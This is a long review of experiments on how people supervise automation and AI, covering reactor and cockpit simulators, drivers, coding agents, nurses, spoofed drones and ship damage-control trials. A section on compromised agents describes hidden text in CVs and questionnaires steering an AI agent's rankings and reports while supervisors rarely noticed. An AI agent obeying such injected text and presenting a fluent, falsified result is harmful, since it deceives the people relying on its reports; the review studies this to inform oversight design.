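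The experiments had no common unit of measurement, since one might count collisions and another the seconds needed to reach a decision, so Onnasch and colleagues summarised the effects by their statistical significance. This method can show that a harm recurs across different tasks but not how large it is, so designers cannot use the meta-analysis to estimate how many more failures an operator will miss.

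As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine conditions, and their workload fell, though less consistently. But they performed worse when the automation failed, and their situational awareness was lower. Wickens calls this pattern the "lumberjack effect". He has since described the effect on awareness as weak, though statistically significant, and cautions that the correlation does not prove that lost awareness causes the poor response to failure.

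The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the feedwater example, a computer that analyses information would report that the level is falling because the valve has lost its signal, while one that selects an action would decide how far the valve should open. The robot-arm results fit this pattern, since the orange line provided analysis and the autopilot took action. Passive processing may explain why the harm begins at this point. The boundary is based on 18 experiments and is a reasonable rule of thumb for designers, but automation that only analyses information may still cause harm.

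### Licensed operators in a full-scale simulator

Most of this evidence comes from simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in full-scale simulators, which reproduce a plant's control room and the behaviour of the plant behind it. If the pooled result applied there, crews with more automation should have done better in routine operation and worse after a failure, but the study did not find this trade-off.

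Researchers have disagreed in print about how useful these laboratory results are. Kaber, who helped devise the ten levels, came to question how useful such schemes are to designers, partly because individual experiments showed inconsistent trends. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that the trade-off model could answer some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified it in some respects and elaborated it in others.

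Jamieson and Skraaning objected more fundamentally. They accepted that Onnasch and colleagues had used reasonable criteria to choose their 18 experiments, but doubted that anyone could use such data to predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that simple and complex technologies differ in kind. A complex system's behaviour emerges from how its parts interact, so they consider it essentially unpredictable. They would rather observe work in complex settings first and derive design principles from that.

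The disagreement is over whether a control room is a harder version of the box game or a different kind of thing. If it is a harder version, the missing trade-off needs explaining, and there are several possible explanations. Licensed crews are scarce and expensive to test, so these studies tend to be small and can miss a real difference. The operators work as a team, which gives them several chances to notice a failure. They also rehearse failures regularly and expect one in a simulator session. A large plant tends to change slowly compared with a robot arm about to hit a table. Experience alone seems a less likely explanation, because the 48 people with air-traffic experience still did worse when their aid first failed.

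If a control room is a different kind of system, the 18 experiments give little reason to expect the trade-off there. The nuclear studies cannot settle this, but they weaken the case for advising power station designers to limit automation so that crews will cope better with failures.

These results are weaker support for the opposite conclusion, that operators can be left to deal with whatever happens. Finding no trade-off means only that crews with more automation did not do detectably worse than crews with less. It doesn't show whether they handled the failure well or badly.

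### Drivers and hazard monitors

Researchers have tested takeover most often in cars. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a 2019 review that found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a car that drives itself under some conditions. Another review found 189 studies on the design of the takeover warning. A car of this type is meant to alert the driver when it reaches its limits, so these experiments mostly test how people respond to an alarm and provide less evidence about what happens when a car fails without warning.

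Automation can also improve a driver's awareness. De Winter and colleagues (2014) point to several cases of this in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a review of earlier experiments. They suggest that drivers who no longer have to steer can give more attention to the road if they have a reason to, but drivers often have no such reason. The review found that awareness fell below the level of manual driving when people did something else in the car. This happened both with adaptive cruise control, which only keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and with more complete automation. Similarly, people in the gauge-watching experiments monitored well until another task competed for their attention.

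The same authors found surprisingly little experimental evidence for another familiar claim, that operators who rely on automation lose their manual skills. Testing it properly would require one group to work with automation for a long time while another group went without, and few people would agree to that. Older memory experiments offer partial evidence. In one from 1958, people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead, then returned one to two years later. In their first 15 minutes back, they did worse than at the end of their training. In general, though, people retain this sort of continuous control well and forget step-by-step procedures more easily.

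Veteran operators may therefore be more likely to forget which panel to use than to overshoot like beginners, as in Bainbridge's example. But even a brief loss of skill is a problem in a takeover, because the operator may have only the first 15 minutes to act.

Some newer experiments on hazard monitoring do not include an automation failure. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and research staff to monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles converged on the car or drone from roughly 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, arriving a little over three seconds later. These hazards could come from eight positions around the car, or from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants used screens,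 a vest that vibrated to show where the hazard was, or both.

Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone. The vest raised their ratings of awareness without adding to their workload, even when the screens were off. This is encouraging for the design of warnings, but participants only reported what they had noticed and never took control, and neither the vehicle nor the vest failed. Participants also rated their own awareness. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which scores on this questionnaire were tied more closely to confidence than were the answers people gave when researchers froze the simulation and tested their knowledge.

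### People checking the work of AI

Confidence was a poor guide in an experiment on AI agents that write software. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least the basics of the Python programming language to complete six short tasks each. In each task, the agent wrote code and the participant decided when it was good enough to hand over. The code first had to pass a set of automatic checks. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

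The researchers prepared the agent's output in advance. In two of the six tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. In the remaining two, the defect was visible because the checks failed and a comment described the problem. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

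They easily identified the visible defects. Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, they fixed 28, or 39 percent. The number of tasks that reached each stage of checking shows that most of the failures did not come from a lack of effort.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
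| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test, one of them by reading the code. The largest drop-off was between making any check and making a relevant one. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to consider what could be wrong with this particular program.

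Participants who missed a silent defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 missed cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish tasks in which people found the defect from those in which they missed it, which is discouraging for efforts to detect inattentive operators with sensors.

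More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegate to AI agents were not measurably better at catching an agent's mistakes. This suggests that knowledge of the work itself is what helps, and long reliance on automation is thought to erode that knowledge.

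Visible failures may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. But those 11 defects came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent. Overall, participants fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before a visible one and 40 percent of those that came after. A short-lived effect is plausible but needs a larger test.

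Participants improved from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, after the researchers showed them their results. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may have come from realising that the experiment contained traps, as one participant said, and operators get no such hint in ordinary work.

Dissanayake and colleagues used short, low-stakes tasks with planted defects, so professionals reviewing important code might do better. But the tasks were easier than a takeover in one respect, because the program did nothing while people examined it and nobody had to steer an aircraft at the same time. Extra time helps an operator only if they know there is something to look for. People who missed a silent defect spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the task, compared with 10.8 minutes for those who fixed it, although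 part of the difference is the time it takes to find and repair a defect.

In hospitals, AI more often advises than acts. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe their study of 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Participants reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. A good reviewer would give high ratings to patients who were about to need emergency care and low ratings to the rest. Participants worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the percentage risk of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data in the patient's record, or with both.

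Participants separated emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100 percent is possible because the ratings can reverse. If someone working alone gives emergencies an average rating of 8 and other patients a 4, a fall of 100 percent would eliminate the four-point gap, and a fall of 120 percent would give the patients in less danger slightly higher ratings.

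The nurses had the patients' data in front of them, and some of the cases the algorithm got wrong were easy for people working without it. They were also doing the assessment themselves, so the out-of-the-loop problem does not explain the result. The researchers' further analysis suggests that the nurses could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, and that its predictions had changed how they read the evidence. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. Highlighting the data is one form of transparency, so this result is a reason not to expect too much from transparency. The side-view display in the air-traffic experiment may have worked better because it gave controllers information they otherwise lacked, while the notes highlighted data the nurses could already see.

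The aid could still be useful overall. If every prediction were either one of the best or one of the worst, with a gain of 60 percent or a loss of 108 percent (the middle of each range), average performance would still improve as long as fewer than about 36 percent of the predictions were misleading. But an average hides the small number of cases in which a nurse misses an emergency that they would have recognised without the aid. The researchers sell no product in the article, but they do promote their own method of testing people and AI together. They argue from this result that nobody should evaluate an AI aid by itself, and that argument is sound regardless of the merits of their method.

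### Short sessions and single faults

These results could be wrong in either direction when applied to a real control room. The experiments may make operators look more alert than they would be at work, for three reasons. Participants had minutes or hours to get used to the automation, whereas operators have years. Even the more reliable gauge-watching computer missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, which constantly reminded participants that it could fail, while someone whose equipment has never failed gets no such reminders. And according to Wickens, people handle the first failure worst, but an experiment can produce only one first failure per participant.

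The choice of participants probably has the opposite effect. Many were students or other volunteers who had only a short training session. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, and licensed nuclear crews did not show the trade-off, which suggests that skilled people lose less. Nobody has run an experiment to show which error is larger, because it would have to keep experts on reliable equipment for months and then surprise them with a failure.

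The experiments resemble combat damage even less. In nearly all of them, one thing went wrong while everything else worked. The gauges were accurate, the controls responded, and the participant was comfortable and unhurt. The robot-arm test came closest to a common-cause failure, since the guidance and the hazard warning failed in the same trial. The complete shutdown of the automation at the end of the 1992 experiment was less severe than it sounds, because the meters still worked, malfunctions still came at a rate of 16 in ten minutes, and each one went away by itself after ten seconds.

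None of these experiments made people choose among many faults on partly broken displays, as the crew of a damaged ship must, and the results for single faults are not enough to predict how well people would do so. An operator who catches four out of five faults when they occur one at a time will not necessarily catch eight out of ten when they occur together, because one fault may hide the symptoms of another.

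## Experiments in which an attacker deceives the operator

Cross-checking instruments works much better against ordinary faults than against an attacker. If each of three gauges gives one wrong reading in 1,000, and the errors are independent, all three are wrong together only about one time in a billion. But an intruder who controls the link that carries all three readings can falsify them all at once.

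Crews also train mainly for faults rather than attacks. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues explain in *A View from the Cockpit* (2020) that engineers identify many aircraft faults during testing, on-board computers report them, and crews usually follow a checklist. An attack may resemble a fault but fit no checklist, or develop without setting off an alarm. According to *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (2019), military operators normally learn to trust their systems rather than suspect them. A University of Virginia report, *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), adds that attacks are too varied and too rare for anyone to plan a solution to each in advance, yet military cybersecurity training has mostly drilled set procedures.

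### Airline pilots and false warnings

Smith and colleagues, from Oxford University and the Swiss defence agency armasuisse, recruited 30 pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320. Each pilot flew a half-hour route in a simulator four times, once for practice and once with each of three attacks. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks on aircraft, but not which systems would be affected or when.

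One simulated attack produced false collision warnings by making a series of non-existent aircraft appear to approach during the flight. An airliner's collision avoidance system first reports nearby traffic and then, if another aircraft comes too close, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or hold. Pilots must comply within seconds. All but one of the pilots followed every instruction for as long as the system gave them, making unnecessary steep climbs and descents. Those who turned the system down to a mode that only reports traffic did so after 4.5 instructions on average. By the end of the flight, 15 pilots had left it in that mode, 11 had switched it off and four still had it fully on. Six pilots also manoeuvred on their own initiative to avoid the false traffic, and two flew back to the departure airport.

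Most of the pilots realised that the warnings were false. Some said they normally get one collision-avoidance instruction a year at most, and air traffic control could not see the other aircraft. But they had no checklist for false collision warnings, and each new alert distracted them from flying. They had to either tolerate the constant distraction or lose a safety system.

The false terrain warning sounded about 500 feet above the ground, during the landing approach, and called for an immediate climb. Twenty pilots broke off the landing, and on average they had begun to climb by about 400 feet. The other ten landed. Seven of those ten had recognised the alarm as false, and five said they could ignore it because the weather was good. On the second approach, 11 of the 20 pilots who had broken off switched the warning system off, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and one broke off again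 and switched it off before the third approach. In all, 12 of the 30 pilots switched it off.

In the third attack, a false landing signal guided the aircraft towards a point too far along the runway, and no alarm sounded. Four pilots noticed they were too high, corrected by eye and landed. The other 26 broke off their first approach at an average of 930 feet, little more than a minute before touchdown. Many said everything had seemed fine until they could see the lights beside the runway, which show whether an aircraft is approaching at the right angle. The attacker had not tampered with these lights. The 26 pilots then chose different ways to land. Nine used satellite navigation, eight kept the sideways guidance from the same landing system, six landed by eye, and three used a radio beacon or radar guidance from controllers.

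*Safety vs. Security* (2019), an earlier version of the study, reported that pilots switched off the attacked safety system in 38 percent of cases. This matches the combined rate for the two warning systems, which pilots switched off in 23 of 60 flights. Most of these decisions were reasonable, since the warnings were false and distracting, but a collision avoidance system that is off cannot warn of a real aircraft. Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought the false collision warnings had made the flight less safe, 19 thought this of the attack on the landing signal, and 14 thought it of the false terrain warnings.

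All 30 pilots handled all three attacks without a major incident, which is good evidence that experienced people can recover from deception when they have time and something genuine to check against. The pilots could see the ground and had several other ways to land. They said that poor visibility, unfamiliar terrain or low fuel would have made the attacks much harder to handle. The researchers also chose attacks meant to disrupt flights rather than cause crashes, because they could not fairly measure split-second reactions on a desktop simulator with generic controls. Each pilot flew without a second crew member, who might have helped, but the pilots were probably more alert than usual because they expected some kind of attack.

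Smith and colleagues also describe two earlier cockpit experiments. In the 2018 experiment, pilots were less able to monitor when an attacker interfered with ground-based navigation, but warnings helped. In the 2019 experiment, pilots noticed most but not all of the attacks on their navigation and flight management systems.

The Oxford team concluded that it is "unrealistic to rely on humans to plug the gap between safety and security". They still recommended adding attacks to simulator training, and 28 of the pilots agreed that this could be valuable. Some pilots worried that such training might teach crews to ignore or distrust working systems. The team would have crews handle attacks much as they handle faults, by extending the existing procedures for diagnosing faults. This approach worked in these flights because the pilots could switch to a source of information that the attacker had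 not interfered with.

### Checking a drone's position against its camera

A drone that receives false satellite navigation signals reports the wrong position on the operator's map, but its camera still shows the ground below. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) at Duke University proposed that operators compare the camera view with the map, and they asked people to do this deliberately.

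The 36 participants each completed two 18-minute sessions, one with six drones and nine hacking alerts and the other with three drones and six alerts. They also had to keep the drones out of hazard areas and count road intersections in the camera images. When an attack began, the drone turned off course by at least 30 degrees, and an alert followed 10 to 20 seconds later. Nearly half the alerts were false. If participants decided an attack was real, they could override the drone and send it home.

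After less than 20 minutes of practice, participants recognised 78 percent of the real attacks and dismissed 84 percent of the false alarms. In 65 percent of the sessions, they judged more than 80 percent of the alerts correctly. Even so, 12 people lost at least one drone.

Checking for attacks had no measurable effect on how accurately people counted intersections. But those who spent longer counting caught fewer attacks, so the two tasks competed for time. Supervising six drones instead of three did not measurably reduce the detection rate, although damage from hazard areas roughly tripled. Participants seem to have kept up with the alerts but given less attention to steering. Those who spent longer on their checks made more mistakes, perhaps because the hard cases took longest.

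*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, analysed 641 of these checks. Participants compared road patterns in 59 percent of them and got 15 percent of those comparisons wrong. Checks based on terrain or on landmarks were wrong about 20 percent of the time. The team then built a planner that sends drones over ground where the comparison should be easy and advises the operator when to make it, while limiting the number of checks. Because the planner cannot observe the attacker's moves, it plans several moves for the drone, then calculates where an attacker could have diverted it over the same period. It receives the drone's true position only when the operator completes a check successfully.

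These experiments had encouraging results for a narrow task. Each alert named a drone, and the operator only had to check whether the map matched the camera feed, which was always accurate. The experiments do not show whether people would notice an attack without an alert, because every attack came with one. A slow drift would also be harder to see than a sharp turn, and Elfar and colleagues expect a capable attacker to prefer the drift.

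### What makes an operator suspicious

Researchers at the University of Virginia studied how such alerts affect the operator. Their detection aid, Sentinel, is a separate, secured monitor on board the vehicle. The university says it looks for behaviour that doesn't fit how the system should perform, and can alert the operator or start an automatic recovery.

In *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems* (2017), Gay tested Air Force personnel who operated a simulated unmanned vehicle with Sentinel's help. The work draws on a theory in which suspicion requires believing that someone may have malicious intent. An operator who thinks a sensor has worn out may doubt its readings, but is not suspicious in this sense until they consider that someone may have tampered with it.

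Gay found that alerts alone did not make operators suspicious. They prompted operators to look for more information, and what operators found could make them suspicious. An alert is therefore of limited use if the operator has no other information to check, or if the attacker controls all of that information. More suspicious operators also tended to respond faster. Gay thought suspicion might affect performance through response time, but did not establish this.

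If Sentinel misses an attack, the operator gets no alert to prompt a search. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* warns against relying too heavily on systems like Sentinel to detect attacks.

According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, one pilot who took part in the Virginia work warned that if an attacker targeted the monitor, its alerts could lead the pilot to make harmful decisions. The 2020 report recommends that operators stay appropriately suspicious throughout a mission, even without an alert. This is sensible for a short mission in a dangerous area, but people are known to be bad at staying vigilant over months of uneventful work.

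### Supervising an AI agent that someone has manipulated

People who supervise an AI agent often rely on the agent's own report of what it did. If hidden text in a document or web page changes the agent's behaviour, they may still receive a fluent result that looks complete.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people each do three of nine simulated tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV changed how the agent ranked job applicants. In another, a falsified questionnaire distorted a medical report. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 percent answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7 percent described the attack correctly.

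Stronger warnings helped, but most people still missed the attack. The detection rate was 20 percent with a reminder beside every reply, and 25 percent with an alert that interrupted the user when the output looked suspicious. The interrupting alert worked best where checking was easy. It raised detection from 10 to 50 percent in a web search task, but only from 8 to 15 percent when the agent was comparing travel options. Some participants who missed the attack said the warnings had made them trust the system more, because they took the warnings as a sign that it was well protected.

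These percentages are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It describes three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also counts 85 participants as having noticed an attack, about twice as many as the percentages imply, so the percentages may refer to single tasks and not to people. Even by that higher count, only 28 percent of the 303 participants noticed an attack. Because every task contained an attack, the study cannot show how often people would have been suspicious of an agent that was working properly.

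Li and colleagues also report that, with the basic disclaimer, people with advanced IT skills noticed slightly fewer attacks than others, 6.8 percent against 9.6 percent. They suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's output without questioning how it worked, but the gap is too small to support a firm conclusion. People who were sure that they could spot problems with AI did about as well as people who were not.

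The ordinary design of a web page can also be manipulative, as when a box is ticked in advance or a charge appears in small print. Designers call these tricks dark patterns. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to do eight web tasks by themselves and to supervise OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. To supervise, participants watched a recording of the agent, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with its actions.

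| Type of manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Information hidden from view | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

People avoided ten of the 16 types more often when supervising and two less often. They avoided the other four every time under both conditions. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the individual figures are rough.

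People did better when supervising the agent than when working alone, even though they understood less of what was on the page. They reported noticing fewer manipulations, and several had looked only at the items the agent selected. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said. They succeeded largely by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, so they did not need to identify the trick. They could stop without consequences, but an operator in charge of an aircraft or a power station rarely can.

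Unexpected behaviour also seems to restore attention. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a regular AI user who had become careless until the AI cited an article that did not exist, which the user said "snapped me out of it". An attacker who wants to stay hidden will try to avoid such surprises.

### Why most alarms may be false

An automatic detector can watch for attacks when people cannot, but if attacks are rare, most alarms from even a very accurate one will be false. The figures below are illustrative.

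Suppose one mission in 1,000 comes under attack, and a detector catches 99 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other missions. In 100,000 missions, the detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks. It also raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 missions without an attack. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 percent, are real.

The share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of missions attacked, *d* the share of attacks detected and *f* the false-alarm rate. Changing *p*, *d* or *f* alone has very different effects on this share.

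| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Detector catches 99.9% of attacks | 9% |
| False alarms on 0.1% of missions | 50% |
| False alarms on 0.01% of missions | 91% |
| 1 mission in 100 attacked | 50% |
| 1 mission in 10 attacked | 92% |

Catching more attacks barely changes how far a crew can trust an alarm. Reducing false alarms changes it a great deal.

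A crew that flies 200 missions a year would hear about two false alarms a year and face a real attack about once in five years. There is a 62 percent chance that its first five alarms would all be false. The crew would be right to conclude that the alarm is usually wrong, but if it therefore ignored the alarm, it would get no benefit from a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks.

Whether an operator should obey an alarm that is usually wrong depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. With about ten false alarms for every real one, obeying makes sense if ignoring a real attack would do more than ten times the harm of a needless response. Obeying a terrain warning easily meets this test. Smith and colleagues estimate that breaking off a landing and trying again costs a little over $200 in fuel for a Boeing 737, which is trivial compared with a crash. Abandoning a military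 mission may do far more harm than repeating a landing, and its commander could reasonably want better evidence first.

A quick check by the operator can supply some of that evidence. The alarm raises the chance of an attack from 0.1 percent to 9 percent. If operators then checked as accurately as the Duke participants, they would confirm about 77 of the 99 real alarms and wrongly confirm about 160 of the 999 false ones. About a third of the confirmed alarms would be real, and the operators would have dismissed 22 real attacks. Requiring a second, equally good detector to agree with the first would instead make 91 percent of alarms real, provided that the two made their mistakes independently and the attacker could not fool both at once.

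The Duke participants may also have had an easier task than operators in service would, because more than half of their alerts were real. People who have learned that 10 out of 11 alerts are false will probably check them less carefully and dismiss more of the real ones.

How much crews should trust an alarm also depends on the threat. In the example, the same detector's alarms are correct 9 percent of the time when one mission in 1,000 is attacked, and 92 percent of the time when one in ten is, as might happen in a war. Crews who had spent years learning to discount the alarm would still do so when fighting began. An enemy could reinforce this habit by setting off false alarms in advance, since the A320 pilots began turning the system down after an average of fewer than five false collision instructions.

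## Trials with damaged ships and aircraft

A missile that hits a warship can cut power, data and cooling together and break the pipes that carry firefighting water. It also destroys the heat and smoke sensors closest to the fire, which the crew needs most. Sensors a little further away may survive but give wrong readings. Sailors who go to investigate run into smoke and jammed doors. The US Navy has recreated many of these conditions, with real fires, aboard a ship it keeps for such tests.

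### Fires aboard the ex-USS Shadwell

The ex-USS Shadwell is a retired landing ship at Mobile, Alabama. The Naval Research Laboratory rebuilt part of it to resemble an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer and used it from 1998 to 2001 to find out how far automation could shrink the damage-control team, the sailors who fight fires and flooding. A destroyer of that class assigned 105 people to this team. After the last trials, Williams, Farley and colleagues concluded in *DC-ARM Final Demonstration Report* (2003) that 45 would be enough.

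Four trials in September 2001 simulated an antiship missile hit on the communications centre without setting off a warhead. The test team opened holes in the decks where the blast would have made them, chained doors shut and lit fuel sprays and stacks of wood, which heated the room to more than 500 °C. In three trials they opened a break in the fire main, the network of pipes that supplies the hoses, and in two they flooded an engine room. They cut off every sensor in the "hit" compartments and scrambled the readings from some of those next door.

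The ship's central computer treated missing sensor data as a sign of damage, and marked neighbouring compartments with dead or abnormal sensors as one damaged area. It then armed water-mist nozzles in the surrounding compartments to stop the fire spreading, and closed valves to isolate the broken pipe. The computer did all this without an order. A damage control officer sent people to places without mist and directed the attack on the fires.

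| Task | 1998, without the central system | 2001, with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the damaged area | 18 minutes on average | 5 to 21 seconds |
| Arm water mist around it | No mist installed | 14 to 32 seconds |
| Post people with hoses around it | Over 19 minutes for the decks above | 3 to 8 minutes |
| Isolate the broken fire main | Over 13 minutes | 57 to 98 seconds |
| Put out the fires in the damaged area | 62 minutes | 37 minutes |

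The time to contain the fire probably matters most, because earlier tests showed that fire can spread to the deck above in as little as ten minutes. The 1998 crew could take longer than that to contain it. The 2001 crew was usually faster, though small fires still started in compartments next to the damaged area.

These figures come from trials with 27 people in 1998 and 24 in 2001, not from a comparison of 105 people with 45. The 24 people were about half of the proposed team, and they faced a fire that covered nearly twice the area of the 1998 fire. Williams and colleagues reasoned that if half the team could handle one hit, the whole team could handle two at once. That is plausible, but they did not test two simultaneous hits.

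Trials in 2000 help to separate the effect of automation from that of better information. The crew had the central display and could control the valves and mist from a console, but people still gave the orders. They put the fires out in 40 minutes, only three minutes slower than with automation a year later. Most of the improvement over 1998 therefore came before the computer began acting by itself, although automation did speed up the first few minutes, when the fire was most likely to spread. The result supports giving people better information, at least when they are already at their stations and expecting a hit.

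### What the display got wrong

The picture was sometimes false. In the first wartime trial, a spike in one temperature sensor produced a report of a raging fire in an empty passageway. The officer waited for investigators to check before posting people around it, and about five and a half minutes later the investigators reported no fire. In the same trial, investigators or control-room staff also recorded fires in three compartments that had none.

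There were more problems in the chief petty officers' quarters, directly above the fire. In the third trial, the mist valve there stuck shut for about 14 minutes while the temperature passed 200 °C. In the fourth, the test team secretly disabled the mist pipe. The computer commanded the mist to start, but the valve returned no signal to show whether water was flowing, and smoke blocked the camera. The room reached nearly 300 °C. Williams and colleagues say in one place that the control room did not know the mist had failed, and in another that the officer guessed it had and posted people outside. They recommended fitting the valves with position indicators.

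Automation that worked could also leave the crew uninformed. Participants complained that the computer isolated broken pipes without an audible alert, so an officer who missed the text on the screen never learned that a pipe had been isolated. The computer then repeated the list of hydrants without water for every compartment with a possible fire. With six such hydrants and four compartments, the officer had to pass on 24 messages or clear them with 48 mouse clicks. The video, the mist controls and sometimes the whole system appeared to lock up, and investigators often could not get through by radio.

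Smoke alarms in peacetime trials showed how a cheap second source of information can help. Grinding a painted wall set off the new fire detectors, but a camera showed the watch supervisor that there was no fire, and nobody went. When welding set them off in a later trial, the video arrived too late and a team turned out for nothing. (Toasting 24 Pop-Tarts, twice, set off no alarm at all.)

### Valves that can act alone

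A missile can hit a central computer, so eight of the 17 valves in Shadwell's fire main had their own pressure sensors and processors. A broken pipe offers little resistance to water, which lets a valve detect a break from local conditions. It can then close without information about the rest of the ship or a message from the control room.

The 2001 trials barely tested this, because the central computer was in charge and the valves' own logic served only as a backup. The computer was given control because it could find a break faster by comparing flows across the whole network. But when a broken pipe and flooding occurred together in the third trial, a badly adjusted pressure sensor led it to shut off more of the fire main than necessary. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had properly measured the difference between central and local control in a large trial. On this evidence,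 the case for local logic rests mostly on the fact that it depends on fewer parts that a hit could destroy.

The trials assumed that after the simulated hit the ship still had propulsion and electrical power, its computer network had already repaired itself, any breaks in the mist pipes were already isolated, and every member of the damage-control team had survived. The team was at battle stations before the impact, the missile always struck the same compartment, and no second missile followed. The scrambled sensor readings were a "best-guess", because the effect of weapons on sensors and control networks was unknown.

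The trials therefore show how quickly a prepared team can work when the control system survives, but not how often it would survive. A warhead might damage the network less than pessimists fear, or it might disable the central computer in the first second, in which case the 1998 column of the table would be the better guide. For this reason, Williams and colleagues recommended testing working systems against real explosions.

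### How small a crew can be

Cost drove the interest in smaller crews. In the Office of Naval Research's *Reduced Ship Manning*, a Navy advisory panel put manpower-related expenses at about 60 percent of the budget and argued that custom and policy, rather than technology, stood in the way of smaller crews. It also reported that foreign navies had mixed results, doing better with ships designed for a small crew than with ships whose crews they cut later. The Naval Postgraduate School's slides, *Automation for Reduced Manning*, set a goal of nobody on damage-control watch and one small repair party.

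The boldest plan was to give the DD-21 destroyer a crew of 95, when existing destroyers had about 300. In *DD21 Land Attack Destroyer*, de la Garza (2001) examined whether so few people could save the ship after severe damage, when a captain would normally call on the entire crew. De la Garza concluded that the cut was feasible if certain conditions held. This conclusion relied on technologies including fully automated damage detection, firefighting and flood control, but people were still needed for much of that work in the Shadwell trials later that year.

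A team of 45, Shadwell's figure, would also have taken nearly half of DD-21's crew, and that figure left out some jobs. Existing destroyers had another 53 sailors to protect rooms full of electronics, where designers were still working out how to use water mist safely. Nobody had yet automated the isolation of damaged electrical and mechanical systems, and Williams and colleagues warned that without that automation the team would need more people.

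A small crew has fewer people in reserve if the hit causes casualties. If 15 members of the damage-control team are disabled, a team of 105 still has 90 people, but a team of 45 has 30, which by Shadwell's measure is enough for one major fire but not for two. However, a smaller crew also means fewer people to be hurt, and a mist nozzle can spray a burning room that a sailor can't enter, as long as the nozzle has water.

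The Navy later reversed some of its reductions in crew size. DD-21 became the Zumwalt class, which went to sea with roughly 150 sailors and an aviation detachment. The Navy also raised the core crew of its Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship designed around automation, from 40 to 50. It began reducing crews on existing ships in 2003 and began restoring them about a decade later. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2017 that maintenance backlogs had grown while crews were smaller.

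These reversals had more to do with tired sailors and neglected equipment than with battle damage, so they do not refute the Shadwell results, but they weaken the case for relying on them. Stuck valves and badly adjusted sensors caused trouble even in four days of trials with specialists at hand, and a crew too small to maintain its automation will have more of both.

### Steering a damaged aircraft

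A ship with a broken fire main can stay afloat while its crew looks for the break, but an aircraft's crew may have only seconds to respond when its controls fail. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to steer a damaged aircraft with whatever parts still work.

Engine thrust can partly replace the control surfaces. More thrust from both engines makes the aircraft climb, and more from one side makes it yaw and then bank, which turns it. But engines take time to respond, and without its control surfaces an airliner tends to rise and sink in slow waves, each of which can last about a minute. A pilot working the throttles by hand can easily correct too late and make the waves bigger. In 1989 the crew of a DC-10 that had lost all hydraulic pressure used the throttles to steer it to Sioux City, Iowa, but it broke up on landing and 112 people died.

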